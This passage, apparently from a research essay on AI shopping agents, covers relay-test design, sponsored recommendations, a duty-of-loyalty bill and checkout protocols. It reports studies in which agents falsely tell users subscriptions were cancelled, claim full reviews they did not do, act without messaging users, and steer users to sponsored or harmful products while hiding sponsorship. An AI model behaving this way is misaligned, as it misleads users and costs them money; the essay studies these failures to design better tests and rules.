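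Other agents act without writing anything. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents instructions that conflicted with a user's stored preferences. The agent settled the conflict by using a tool in 887 runs, and in 876 of those it sent no text with the action. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate software for people on tasks in which confirming a request could cause harm. In one condition, Kimi K3 made a harmful confirmation in 38.1% of runs, and in 37.8% of runs it did so without flagging the risk.

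Even an agent that notices a suspicious charge may pay it. In *ScamWorld* (2026), a test with fraudulent websites, agents went ahead in 328 of 1,433 payment runs after raising a concern. Some treated the user's spending limit as approval of unexpected fees. An agent with permission to find a gym "for under $35 a month" could likewise treat that limit as approval of a $50 joining fee.

Agents can also give users a false report after the task. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) includes subscriptions that are hard to cancel. In 184 of the 440 such runs that ended without a cancellation, the agent told the user that the subscription was cancelled. A gym member who believed such a report would keep paying $30 a month. One very small model produced 108 of the false reports, so the overall rate is a poor estimate of how often leading agents make them.

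### Evaluations that measure the wrong thing

A test can give precise results without measuring what its designers intended. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) reports this problem in its own simulation of hotel bookings. Two rules meant to protect buyers seemed to increase the combined gain to buyers and sellers by 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8 units in models of three sizes. But the agents under those rules also used a different offer format and a better procedure for choosing optional extras. When every agent used the same format and procedure, the rules changed the combined gain by +7.2, −13.9 and +23.8 units.

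The remaining effects were unstable. Zhu and Chang took the four buyers with the largest gains and ran each case three more times. The average gain fell from 229 units in single runs to 37.6, with a margin of error that included zero. They recommend calling a result "invalid" when a known design flaw prevents the intended interpretation, and "inconclusive" when there is too little evidence. By that standard, their original result was invalid and the corrected one was inconclusive, so it is still unclear whether the rules work.

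If a test of how well agents relay terms to users gives one agent the terms through a data feed but requires another to read them on a web page, a difference in their scores might come from how they received the terms rather than from the agents themselves.

Simulated users are another weakness of these tests. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who were more cooperative and gave more detail at the start. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer who gives a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes part of the task without changing the score. In a relay test, the most damaging case would be a simulated user who asks about exit charges because its instructions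 mention them. The agent would then get credit for answering a question that a real user might never ask.

The software around the model also affects the score. In Huyut's simulated bank, one Qwen model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a second copy of the model reviewed its actions, and 82.1% when it had to search for the policy. It ranked first of four models in one set-up and last in the other, although the margins of error overlapped. Anyone reporting a relay score should therefore describe the complete agent, including its software and settings.

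### How to build a relay test

A relay test measures relay recall in full conversations that can end in a purchase. The design below uses 60 contracts, including the fitness subscription.

For each contract, the tester builds a small working shop with a sales page, a checkout and linked terms. Each item goes where sellers usually put it. The companies are invented, so the agent can't answer from memory. Each contract has the three versions used in the paired test: the original, one with a fact changed and one with the same fact reworded.

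Two people then check whether the shop's pages settle each item, using the ratings in *Get In, Decide, Prove*: determinate, indeterminate or unknown. If the pages don't settle an item, the correct answer is to say so.

*User goals.* Each user has a request, some private facts and a rule for deciding. The fitness user might join only if leaving after three payments would cost no more than $150 in total. The tester tries three requests:

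- "Is this a good deal?"
- "Find me a gym for under $35 a month and sign me up."
- "What would it cost me to leave early?"

The third request helps explain failures on the other two. If an agent answers it correctly but never mentions the exit charge in response to the other two, it can understand the clause, and the problem is how it selects what to report.

The simulated user knows only what the agent has said and doesn't ask about items the agent hasn't raised, except in the third request. A model estimates the cost the user would expect, and a fixed rule determines the user's decision. The fitness user joins after reading the agent's original message, which suggests a cost of $90, but would decline if they knew the cost was $275.

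The tester sets the decision point for each contract before running the test. The shop has a simulated clock, and the agent can message the user on each simulated day, so reminders sent before the decision point count. The agent must also be able to message the user before it orders, because otherwise the test itself would prevent it from informing the user beforehand.

The answer key is the same weighted list used to score a summary, with items added based on what each user tells the agent. If the fitness user mentions a wheelchair, for example, the key also includes the fact that the entrance has steps.

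For scoring, the shop records which pages the agent opened, the text it received, and the time of every message and order. A judge answers a closed question about each item and must quote the words that convey it, as in Li and colleagues' study. The shop's records then show what kind of failure occurred.

| What the records show | Classification |
|---|---|
| The agent never received the text that contains the item | Not read |
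| The agent received the text but no message mentions the item | Omitted after reading |
| A message misstates the item | Distorted |
| The first correct message came after the decision point | Late |

An agent's own statements about what it read aren't enough for these tests. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs were misleading, because the agent claimed a full review or didn't disclose what it hadn't read.

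The tester should also check purchases in the shop's records instead of asking a model judge whether the agent succeeded. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested how well model judges could spot false claims of success in conversations from τ²-bench. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and confident closing language often misled them.

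The main results are relay recall at the decision point, the share of runs with a material distortion, and the share of users who accepted a contract that their own rule would have rejected. The last figure measures harm that a check of the final purchase would miss. The tester should also count users who rejected a contract they would otherwise have accepted, since false warnings do harm too. The results should include the number of questions the agent asked, because an agent could raise its recall by constantly interrupting the user.

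Average scores can hide unreliable behaviour. Yao and colleagues therefore measure the chance that an agent succeeds in every one of several attempts at the same task. GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of succeeding in all eight attempts was only about 25%. An agent that conveys the exit charge in 90% of independent runs would convey it in all eight runs only 43% of the time.

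*Controls.* Before testing a real agent, the tester runs simple scripted agents whose results are predictable.

| Scripted agent | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Sends nothing and buys nothing | Relay recall of 0% |
| Buys at once and reports after the decision point | Relay recall of 0%, with every correct item marked late |
| Pastes in the whole contract | Credit only for items in the first 100 words |
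| Adds "an exit charge applies" to every message | A distortion when the contract has no exit charge |
| Sends the 40-word fitness message suggested earlier | Full credit for all six fitness items |

If any of these agents gets a different result, the test is invalid until the tester finds out why. All real agents should receive the same terms and requests. To learn whether a new prompt or data feed helps, the tester should change nothing else. An experiment that adds missing facts to a message also needs one comparison in which the message only gets longer and another in which the conversation restarts with the message unchanged.

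With 60 contracts, three versions, three requests and five runs of each combination, the test produces 2,700 conversations for each agent. The repeated runs show how consistent the agent is but don't add new contracts, so even if the agent mentioned all 60 exit charges every time, the upper limit on its omission rate would still be about 5%.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having real people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. In a relay test, those people should also answer a question before they decide, such as "What would you pay in total if you left after three payments?" Someone who answers $90 has not understood the terms, even if the agent's message included all six items.

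## Sellers and agent providers with a reason to hide terms

An agent that leaves out the fitness company's exit charge may have missed it in a long contract, or the omission might earn someone money, for example if the agent provider receives $20 for each new member. The user gets the same message and owes the same $135 in both cases. Making the agent better at reading contracts should reduce honest errors, but omissions that earn someone money could continue anyway.

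### What an agent provider gains

A provider can earn commissions, sell advertising, promote its own shop or accept payment for a higher ranking. By the earlier estimate, mentioning the exit charge would lead 10 in 100 users to turn the offer down and save an average of $13.50 per user. If the provider earns a $20 commission for each new member, mentioning the charge would cost it an average of $2 per user.

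Some of these conflicts are already possible. Wu, Liu and colleagues note in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026) that OpenAI has started to put advertisements in ChatGPT. The law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher list Walmart, Amazon and Target among the companies with AI shopping tools in *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, published in The Regulatory Review. They warn that a dominant retailer's agent could favour the retailer's own products, and that this may be much harder to detect than a salesperson's bias, but they don't report a measured case.

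A model may also favour its maker's products without being told to. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling*, a newsletter article, describes a test in which coding agents chose between software kits. Claude chose the kit from its maker, Anthropic, more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. When the prompt described the rival's kit as better, Codex mostly switched but Claude didn't. A model may simply have more information about its maker's tools, but a shopping agent with the same habit would still send users to its maker's shop.

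### Experiments with sponsored recommendations

Wu and colleagues tested how 23 models behave when the company that runs them earns a commission. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant. Its instructions, which the user couldn't see, suggested but did not require prioritizing certain airlines. The researchers chose the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so a model's bias toward a particular brand couldn't explain the results.

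In the first experiment, each model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The table gives some results from this and the other experiments. Where it shows two figures, the paper's abstract and introduction give different numbers.

| What the model did | Share of trials |
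|---|---|
| Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight | Grok 4.1 Fast 83%, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37%, Claude 4.5 Opus 28% |
| Suggested a sponsored alternative when the user had asked for a different brand | Grok 4.1 100%, GPT-5.1 88% or 94% |
| Concealed prices that made the sponsor look bad | Qwen 3 Next 24% or 29% |
| Did not disclose the sponsorship | Claude 4.5 Opus 98%, GPT-5.1 89% |
| Recommended a sponsored service likely to harm the user, such as a predatory loan | GPT-5.1 71% |

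Some rates count only trials that met a precondition, so the 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus may cover only the trials in which it recommended a sponsor. It did that less often than the other models in the table.

The models rarely lied about facts. They more often praised the sponsored option or left something out, and a check for unsupported claims alone would miss a concealed price. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* (October 2026) calls agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing", in which companies use what they know about a person to decide what to charge.

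*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the experiment shows only that models follow instructions, and that the cheapest flight isn't always the best one. The first point is partly right, because the study provides no evidence that any company steers its users this way. But some models often declined to follow the instruction, and because it was only a suggestion, the study also shows how little a provider would have to do to steer users. The second point matters less for disclosures, since a user might prefer a more expensive airline but hardly anyone prefers an exit charge they haven't heard about.

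Users may be able to undo an agent's preference for sponsored products by asking for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four sponsorship experiments with twelve models and found that a request of about thirty tokens removed the preference in every model. The remedy didn't apply to harmful sponsored products, and it protects only users who know to ask. A table probably helps, as a fixed list of required items does, because a blank cell under "exit charge" is easier to notice than a missing sentence.

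Other people may not notice the influence. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites a finding that 49% of users can't detect advertisements embedded in a chatbot's answers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose an eBook through an ordinary search page, a chatbot that listed sponsored titles first, or a chatbot instructed to nudge them toward those titles. The first paper reports that persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored products.

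The people who had talked to the persuasive chatbot were not significantly less willing to keep their book when offered $1 instead. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), which reports 2,012 participants across two experiments, treats this result as real evidence about human behaviour. The result doesn't settle whether steering is harmless for subscriptions, because a reader can judge a book soon after opening it, whereas a gym member may learn about the exit charge only when they try to leave.

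An agent could also steer a user by choosing which questions to ask, a possibility that *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* examines. If the agent asks which classes the user enjoys but never how long they expect to stay, the exit charge may not come up.

Having a second agent check the first would help only if the second had independent information. *The Illusion of Choice* tested a system that retrieved evidence from corrupted sources and was told to slant its presentation of that evidence. In an artificial decision task, the system reduced the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 percentage points and the accuracy of AI agents' decisions by up to 28.

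### How sellers can adapt

A seller can influence what an agent reports without paying the provider. If most agents compare monthly prices, the fitness company could cut its price to $25 and raise the joining fee to $110. The first paid year would still cost $410, but an agent that reported only the monthly price would make that year look $60 cheaper than before. A user who left after three payments would owe $297.50 instead of $275.

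The company could also change where it puts the exit charge. In a data feed, it could describe the charge in a free-text "additional information" field instead of a named price field. In the contract, it could open the clause with "Members may cancel at any time" and put the payment condition two sentences later, so a short summary is likely to keep the opening and drop the condition. A page may even contain hidden instructions for the agent.

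Sellers can also use manipulative page designs, often called dark patterns, such as boxes ticked in advance and cancellation processes with needless steps. Some of these may work less well on agents than on people, because an agent that reads a page's code may never see how large and bright an "accept" button is. But the same agent may not notice that a warning is in pale grey.

Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, had an agent look for such designs on the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. California law lets people request the data these companies hold about them, and the agent followed the steps for doing so. The researchers compared its verdicts with human ones on 100 of the sites. Its best version detected and explained several kinds of obstruction well, but it had trouble judging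 how visually prominent something was, sometimes guessed where to go next, and got stuck on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block software.

It is easier to recognise a manipulative design when asked to look for one than to resist it during a purchase. The study therefore suggests where a shopping agent might fail, but not how often.

### A simulated market in which sellers respond

Most experiments with shopping agents keep the seller's behaviour fixed. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated a car-rental market in which sellers could respond. Qwen3.8-27B played 200 renters and their assistants, and Gemma-4-31B played six sellers.

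The sellers advertised a rate of about $70 a day, below their cost of $80, and made up the difference through two fees. One fee, of up to $15, applied if the renter returned the car without enough fuel, and only the renter could avoid it. The other, of up to $12, was for extras the seller had preselected. The renter could cancel these online before a deadline stated deep in the contract.

Half of the renters received an assistant. In one version it could only give advice, and in another it could cancel the extras itself once the renter approved. Sellers could change their prices, move a fee from the listing to a clause or an appendix, and make cancellation harder. Huang and Xiao ran each market under three conditions: without assistants, with assistants and sellers that didn't adapt, and with assistants and sellers that did. The table compares these conditions for assistants that could cancel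 the extras.

| Outcome, averaged over 30 markets | Change per day |
|---|---|
| Spending by renters with assistants, if sellers don't adapt | $13.70 less |
| Spending by renters with assistants, once sellers adapt | $8.70 less |
| Advertised daily rate, once sellers adapt | $4.40 more |
| Spending by renters who never had an assistant | $0.38 more, with a margin of error of $0.94 |

The sellers took back about a third of the savings, but mainly by lowering their fees and raising the daily rate, which is a more open way to charge. About a fifth of the time they charged no fees at all. In economic theory, people without assistants pay for other people's savings in such a market, because they face the higher rate and still pay the fees. Huang and Xiao had estimated this cost at $3.60 a day using a simpler model built in advance, but they found no clear effect in the simulation.

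That result is fragile. In the first ten markets, renters without assistants paid $1.71 more, with a margin of error of $1.61. In the other twenty, they paid $0.28 less, with a margin of error of $1.14. The paper's results include all thirty markets, although its discussion of limitations describes the last twenty as still running. Prices were still changing when the simulation ended.

A bigger limitation is that the simulated renters read the terms on 82.5% of days, while hardly any real shoppers open linked terms. Sellers have less to gain from hiding a fee when nearly everyone reads about it. When Huang and Xiao replaced the renters with simple programs that didn't read, the sellers obstructed cancellation at half of the shops, and people without assistants paid $5.60 more. Real users whose agents leave out fees may face a market more like the one with programs that didn't read.

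Obstructing cancellation was also very effective against assistants. Renters cancelled the extras in time in 36% of rentals on their own and in 97% with an assistant that could act for them. When the seller accepted cancellations only by phone, the rate with an assistant was at most 13%. An agent that reports a cancellation deadline should therefore also report how the user has to cancel.

The sellers' behaviour depended heavily on the model that played them. With a different model, sellers charged no fees 87% of the time and never obstructed cancellation. About $3.70 of the $8.70 saving arose because unassisted renters sometimes failed to book a car and had to take expensive taxis, which is unrelated to fees. Real people may fail to book less often. Since none of the assistants had a reason to hide anything, the simulation doesn't show what happens when sellers pay the assistants' providers.

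### Experts that know more than their customers

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studied AI systems that could profit from withholding information. GPT-5.1 played four experts and four consumers in a market similar to car repair. Each consumer had a big or a small problem, with equal probability, but only the experts knew which. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 units and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 units and fixed both kinds. A consumer gained 10 units if the expert solved the problem, minus the price, or could stay out of the market and receive 1.6 units.

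Without any rule, an expert could provide the wrong treatment or charge for the expensive one after providing the cheap one. Erlei and Meub compared this with two other arrangements:

| Rule | What the expert must do | Total income that theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nothing | 12 |
| Verifiability | Charge the price of the treatment it provided | 24 |
| Liability | Solve the consumer's problem | 24 |

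In single-round markets, few consumers took part unless experts were liable or were instructed to maximise everyone's combined income. When the market lasted 16 rounds, prices fell and most consumers joined, but the experts kept cheating unless they were instructed to consider other people's income. A verifiability rule did no better than having no rule.

In theory, an expert who earns the same margin on every treatment has no reason to recommend the wrong one. For example, an expert might charge 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, and earn 1 unit from either. Consumers should look for such equal margins, but the GPT-5.1 consumers looked mainly for low prices. A shopping agent has the same weakness if it compares monthly gym fees without asking how each gym makes its money.

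These results give only limited support for liability. The simulation enforced it automatically, whereas a real user has to discover and prove the problem. Liable experts could also still overcharge. Erlei and Meub used one model and an abstract game, and they didn't test liability over 16 rounds. But the effect of the experts' instructions is relevant to agent providers, because a provider writes its agent's instructions and users normally can't see them.

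### A test that varies who profits

To tell a paid omission from a mistake, a tester can keep the contract, the user's request and the agent the same, and change only who benefits from the sale. An agent that leaves out the exit clause because the wording is confusing should do so about equally often in every version. If it leaves the clause out more often when its provider earns a commission, the commission is the likely cause.

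The following results are invented. They come from 60 contracts that each include an exit charge and a free trial.

| Who profits if the user joins | Messages that convey the exit charge | Messages that convey the free trial |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody mentioned | 54 | 58 |
| The provider has a partnership with the seller but earns nothing | 53 | 58 |
| The provider earns a commission from the seller | 36 | 59 |
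| The provider earns a commission from a rival | 55 | 51 |

The agent omits six exit charges even when nobody profits, which is its ordinary error rate. With a commission from the seller, it omits 18 more. The tester can use McNemar's test again to check whether chance could explain the difference.

Omissions of the free trial show the direction of the bias. The commission doesn't make the agent omit more free trials, as it should if it merely distracted the agent or shortened its messages. When a rival pays instead, the agent omits more free trials but hardly any more exit charges. Relay recall over all items could hide this pattern, so the tester should calculate it separately for items that attract buyers and items that deter them. The partnership without payment controls for the effect of adding a company's name to the instructions.

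Published experiments have introduced a motive in two ways. *AgentDecept* (2026) gives the agent a simulated bonus for achieving a sponsor's preferred result, without telling the user. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tests a subtler influence, the personal incentives of a fictional company's chief executive. In 5,757 trials, eight leading models recommended investments for the company while reporting to a supervisor, and their advice shifted toward those incentives. A relay test should therefore include a version that only mentions the commission, without asking the agent to act on it, so that a change in the agent's message can't be explained as simply following an instruction.

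The test works best with the provider's cooperation, because an outsider can't switch a real commission on and off. A commercial preference may also come from the model's training or from separate software that ranks the offers, in which case changing the instructions wouldn't reveal it. An outsider could compare an agent's messages before and after a provider signs a deal, though the provider might have updated the model in the meantime. A clear result would show that the payment changed the message, but not that anyone at the company intended it to.

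### A duty of loyalty

One proposed remedy is to require agents to put their users first. US Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026, under which agents would act "with a duty of loyalty to their user", according to a summary from the Office of Senator Warner (2026). He introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July, with no other sponsor listed, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*). It does not appear to have advanced by early December.

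The June draft, Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, would prohibit an agent from managing a user's purchases in a way that benefits the agent to the user's detriment, causes reasonably foreseeable harm, or conflicts with the user's instructions or reasonable expectations. The agent would also have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Users couldn't waive these duties, even by accepting terms of service. The FTC would enforce them and, when setting a fine, would have to count each affected user as a separate violation.

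An agent that hid the exit charge to earn a commission would probably break these rules, though the draft's list of duties doesn't expressly require an agent to disclose commissions or pass on a seller's terms. The draft prohibits harmful conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent", but it defines that agent as software, and the commission goes to the provider. The rule on foreseeable harm may still cover this case. The draft applies to agents that deal with platforms with more than 50 million American customers a month, so it might not cover a purchase on a small gym's own website.

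The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill doesn't say who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. The firm expects the duties to strain businesses that depend on targeted advertising and push providers toward subscriptions or flat fees. Such fees might remove some conflicts of interest but could also put agents out of reach of people who can't pay them. The firm also says that sellers will try to influence agents directly, and that it may be hard to tell legitimate persuasion from improper interference.

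Another objection is that AI systems are too complex for anyone to guarantee their loyalty. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* replies that if companies can't make their agents act in good faith, that is a reason not to release them, rather than a reason not to regulate them. This reply is persuasive when an agent omits terms because of a commission, but too strict for ordinary errors, which no provider can eliminate. A regulator can tell the two apart by comparing the agent's messages with and without the commission, even if it doesn't understand how the model works internally.

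### Disclosing commercial ties and auditing agents

Bartholomew and Becher propose standard labels that would show which sources an agent consults, whether it favours affiliated sellers and how it weighs its recommendations. Outside auditors would verify the labels. But such a label would be another mandated disclosure, and few people may read it. A sentence next to the recommendation, such as "We earn $20 if you join", would be harder to miss. Models often failed to mention sponsorship in the experiments by Wu and colleagues, so the provider's software should add that sentence instead of leaving it to the model.

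A user who knows the provider earns $20 may be more suspicious but still won't know about the exit charge. The label therefore has to appear alongside the required items.

Independent audits could check both, if auditors can see the provider's commercial agreements and run the agent with and without them. Warner's draft would let the FTC recognise independent bodies to certify agents. Certification would create a presumption that the agent complies, which others could challenge with evidence. The FTC couldn't recognise a body that earns most of its revenue from one provider or platform. But a body that earned a third of its revenue from each of three providers would meet that rule and might still be reluctant to fail any of their agents.

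The draft also requires agents to keep records of "actions taken on the user's behalf" and show them to the user on request. It doesn't expressly require records of the terms an agent read or the instructions its provider gave it. Without those records, an auditor could see that the agent bought a gym membership, but not whether it had found the exit charge or been given a reason not to mention it.

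## Carrying disclosures through checkout to the person

The fitness company's exit charge is one clause in a 5,000-word contract. An agent has to find it, interpret it and reword it, and each step can fail even if nobody pays the agent to hide the charge. If the company also published the charge as data, in a named field with a fixed meaning, the agent could copy it, and the checkout screen could show it without relying on the agent's wording.

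### The subscription written as data

The following invented format describes the subscription for someone who joins in New York on 4 January 2027. It adds a cancellation method to the example.

```json
{
  "trial_ends": "2027-01-11T00:00:00-05:00",
  "cancel_trial_before": "2027-01-10T00:00:00-05:00",
  "joining_fee": {"amount": 50, "currency": "USD", "due": "trial_end"},
  "recurring_price": {"amount": 30, "currency": "USD", "period": "month"},
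  "minimum_payments": 12,
  "exit_charge": {"share_of_remaining_payments": 0.5},
  "cancellation_method": "website"
}
```

The deadline is an exact time, so the agent doesn't have to count days. It also includes a time zone, so a member travelling in Los Angeles can work out that the last moment to cancel is 9 p.m. on 9 January.

The exit charge is a rule because the amount depends on when the member leaves. Ordinary software can use it to calculate the total cost of leaving after *n* payments, for any *n* from 1 to 12:

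total cost = 50 + 30*n* + 0.5 × 30 × (12 − *n*) = 230 + 15*n*

That gives $245 after one payment, $275 after three and $410 after twelve. No language model has to do the arithmetic.

If the exit charge field is missing, it could mean that there is no charge or that the company didn't fill it in, so the format should require sellers to write "none". Some terms don't fit in a data field, such as a clause under which the company "may" waive the charge for members who move away. A term like this needs a sentence of text, so the data should link to the original clause. If the data and the clause conflict, the law could hold the seller to whichever is better for the consumer.

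Existing laws offer partial models. Busch points to Article 14(1) of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires key information in an "easily accessible and machine-readable format". But a file that software can open may still contain only prose. The digital product passport is more detailed, but it describes the product, and the fitness user needs to know about the contract.

The closest model is the American broadband label. Under rules that took effect in 2024, internet providers had to show a standard label at the point of sale, with the monthly price, one-time fees, contract length and any early termination fee. A gym label could use almost the same rows. Providers also had to publish the broadband label's information in machine-readable form, but in October 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which wrote the rules, proposed dropping that requirement.

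### What the commerce protocols carry

A seller will probably use a commerce protocol, a shared set of rules for exchanging offers and orders between its software and the agent's, rather than invent its own format. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes one such standard, ACP, which Stripe created with OpenAI and Meta. Google and Shopify support another, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) works inside a commerce protocol and adds signed records of what the user authorised.

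The table draws on OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, UCP's *Checkout Capability* and *Schema Reference*, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*. OpenAI's guide uses the September 2025 version of ACP. The current version, from April 2026, may have other fields.

| Protocol | Where fees go | Where terms go | What the user should see |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACP | `totals` | `messages`, `links` | Messages and links |
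| UCP | `totals`, payment schedules | `messages`, `policies`, `links` | Every line of `totals`, every warning, and links |
| AP2 | Inside the seller's checkout | Inside the seller's checkout | The checkout itself, or only the limits on what the agent may buy |

Showing a link to the terms does little good because so few people open it. UCP's warnings are more useful. If a seller marks a warning as a "disclosure", UCP requires the platform (the app in which the user shops) to show the text next to the item it concerns. The platform can't hide or collapse the warning or let the user dismiss it. A platform that can't meet these conditions, presumably including a voice assistant, must send the user to the seller's own page.

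The fitness company could send this disclosure: "12-month minimum. Leaving early costs half of the remaining payments." The user would see it beside the subscription even if the agent had just written "you can cancel any time". This is the most promising feature in the three specifications because the seller's words would reach the user without the agent summarizing them.

Under UCP, however, the seller has to work out which disclosures apply, and the platform shows what it receives. If the seller puts the exit charge only in a `policies` entry, the platform doesn't have to show it. A disclosure doesn't stop the purchase, so a seller that also wants the user to acknowledge the charge has to hand the checkout over to the user for review.

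The core checkout has no dedicated field for a minimum term, an exit charge or a trial deadline. The company could list the joining fee and monthly payments in a payment schedule, which gives each payment's amount and describes when it is due. The exit charge doesn't fit a schedule because it is owed only if the member leaves, but an extension or a custom policy could carry it. UCP's `ask` feature also lets an agent question the seller in ordinary language, for example about what it costs to leave after three months, but this helps only if the agent raises the question.

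The ready-made disclosures available so far mostly concern product safety. Shopify's *Product disclosures* explains how merchants on its shop platform can store warnings as data and send them to agents through UCP. Shopify supplies eight standard types, four for chemical exposure under California's Proposition 65 and four for choking hazards. A gym would have to write a custom entry. Shopify's system passes on each disclosure's wording unchanged, but its sample code for ordinary web shops hides the full text until the shopper opens it, which UCP forbids agents from doing. An agent's user could therefore see a warning more clearly than someone browsing the shop.

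### What a signed record proves

AP2 exists to show that an agent had permission to buy. When the user is present, the process has five steps:

1. The seller signs a file containing the checkout and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent prepares two mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. A hash, a short code that changes if anything in the checkout changes, ties both to the seller's file.
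3. A "trusted surface" shows the user the checkout and obtains a signature.
4. The seller and the payment companies verify the mandates.
5. They return signed receipts.

AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the trusted surface, the screen where the user approves the purchase, can't use a language model. The agent therefore can't rephrase what the user sees there.

The checkout mandate is good evidence that the seller offered a particular checkout and that the user approved it. UCP requires the mandate to contain the seller's full checkout response and describes mandates as evidence of user consent that someone may need to verify months later. Both the seller and the agent can keep a copy, so the agent provider no longer controls all the evidence.

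But a user can consent to a purchase without being informed about it. If the checkout contains only a link to the terms, the signature covers the link and not the text on the page at the time. The mandate also doesn't include the agent's conversation with the user. So in a dispute over the $135 exit charge, the record could show that the user approved the membership, but not that the agent had promised the user could cancel any time.

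The gap is widest when the user isn't present. In AP2's autonomous mode, the user signs a set of limits in advance, and the agent later signs the checkout with its own key. Suppose the user signs "a gym for under $35 a month" on Monday and the agent finds the fitness company on Thursday. The company's software checks the $30 monthly price against the $35 limit and accepts the order. Every signature is valid, but the user has never seen the 12-month minimum or the $410 total.

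AP2 states that verified mandates can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". In autonomous mode, they can serve as evidence only that the user saw the limits, because the user didn't see the final checkout.

| Question in a dispute | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the seller offer this checkout? | The seller's signature |
| Did the user authorise the purchase? | The user's signature on the checkout, or on limits that allow it |
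| Could the user see the exit charge in time? | A record of the screen as it appeared before the user approved |
| Did the agent describe the charge correctly? | The agent's messages |
| Did the user understand it? | The user's own answer to a question about the cost |

AP2 is designed to answer the first two questions, and in direct mode it helps with the third. If a court treated the signature as an answer to all five, users would be worse off than before, because the company would have a stronger record against them and they would know no more about the contract.

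Better limits would help. AP2 lets developers define new ones, so a user could cap the total commitment at $100 or refuse any exit charge. But software can enforce such a limit only if the checkout includes the commitment or the charge in a machine-readable field.

### Compliance by protocol

*Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, Busch's July 2026 paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, recommends moving to "compliance by protocol". Companies would build information duties, consent and redress into the technical rules through which agents buy. Busch argues that many consumer rules presuppose a person looking at a screen, so an agent that orders through a data connection can make compliance "structurally impossible". He thinks building the duties into the protocol would make compliance largely self-enforcing.

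For the fitness subscription, the seller's software might block an offer with an empty exit-charge field. A payment company could go further and refuse to collect a $50 joining fee that was missing from the signed checkout. That would apply the EU rule that consumers don't owe additional charges the seller failed to disclose, and give sellers a reason to fill in the fields.

Industry advocates also want rules that suit agents, though their main worry is delay. Clemens argues in *Agentic Commerce is Coming* that regulation written for people will slow agentic commerce because it leaves companies uncertain. His leading example is Regulation E, the American rule on disputed electronic payments, which is unclear about what happens when an agent orders the wrong item. Companies may raise prices to cover that uncertainty.

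This is a fair argument for clearer rules but a weak one for fewer disclosures. Clemens's examples concern payment disputes and corporate audits, and he asks regulators to confirm that people who use agents keep their right to dispute errors. The argument applies better to formatting requirements such as 16-point type, though a legislature could replace those with a duty to show the APR first.

Compliance by protocol faces more practical objections. The present fields don't cover everything the fitness company must disclose, so the protocol can't enforce the missing disclosures. The companies that write the protocols also profit from completed sales, so they may be slow to add a field that discourages buyers. A regulator could instead specify the required fields for each type of contract and leave the technical format to industry.

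False data is harder to prevent. A protocol can require a number in the exit-charge field, but a seller could enter zero and keep the charge in its contract. Data can also be wrong by accident. One sample response in OpenAI's guide lists the tax on an item as 30, meaning 30 cents, in one place and as "0.30" in another. Software that read the second figure in cents would understate the tax a hundredfold. Someone therefore has to compare the data with the contract and with what customers pay. Shopify leaves legal responsibility for disclosures with the merchant.

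Many purchases will also take place outside any protocol. Mastercard's *Developer Playbook on Preparing for Agentic Commerce* describes browsers and personal agents that read a shop's ordinary pages through their code, accessibility labels or screenshots. It advises merchants to focus for now on making those pages work for agents, because the protocols are still changing. A law that applied only to protocol sales would not cover people who buy this way. Requiring sellers to publish a standard file on their own websites, as the broadband rules did, would cover them as well as people who buy through a protocol.

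Busch wanted the EU's Digital Fairness Act to settle these questions. The Commission's November proposal addresses agents but is not yet law, so for now sellers and agent providers have to work out how existing law applies to the protocols. Busch accepts that regulating early risks misjudging a developing technology, but he thinks waiting is riskier because harmful practices could become entrenched.

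### Confirmation screens

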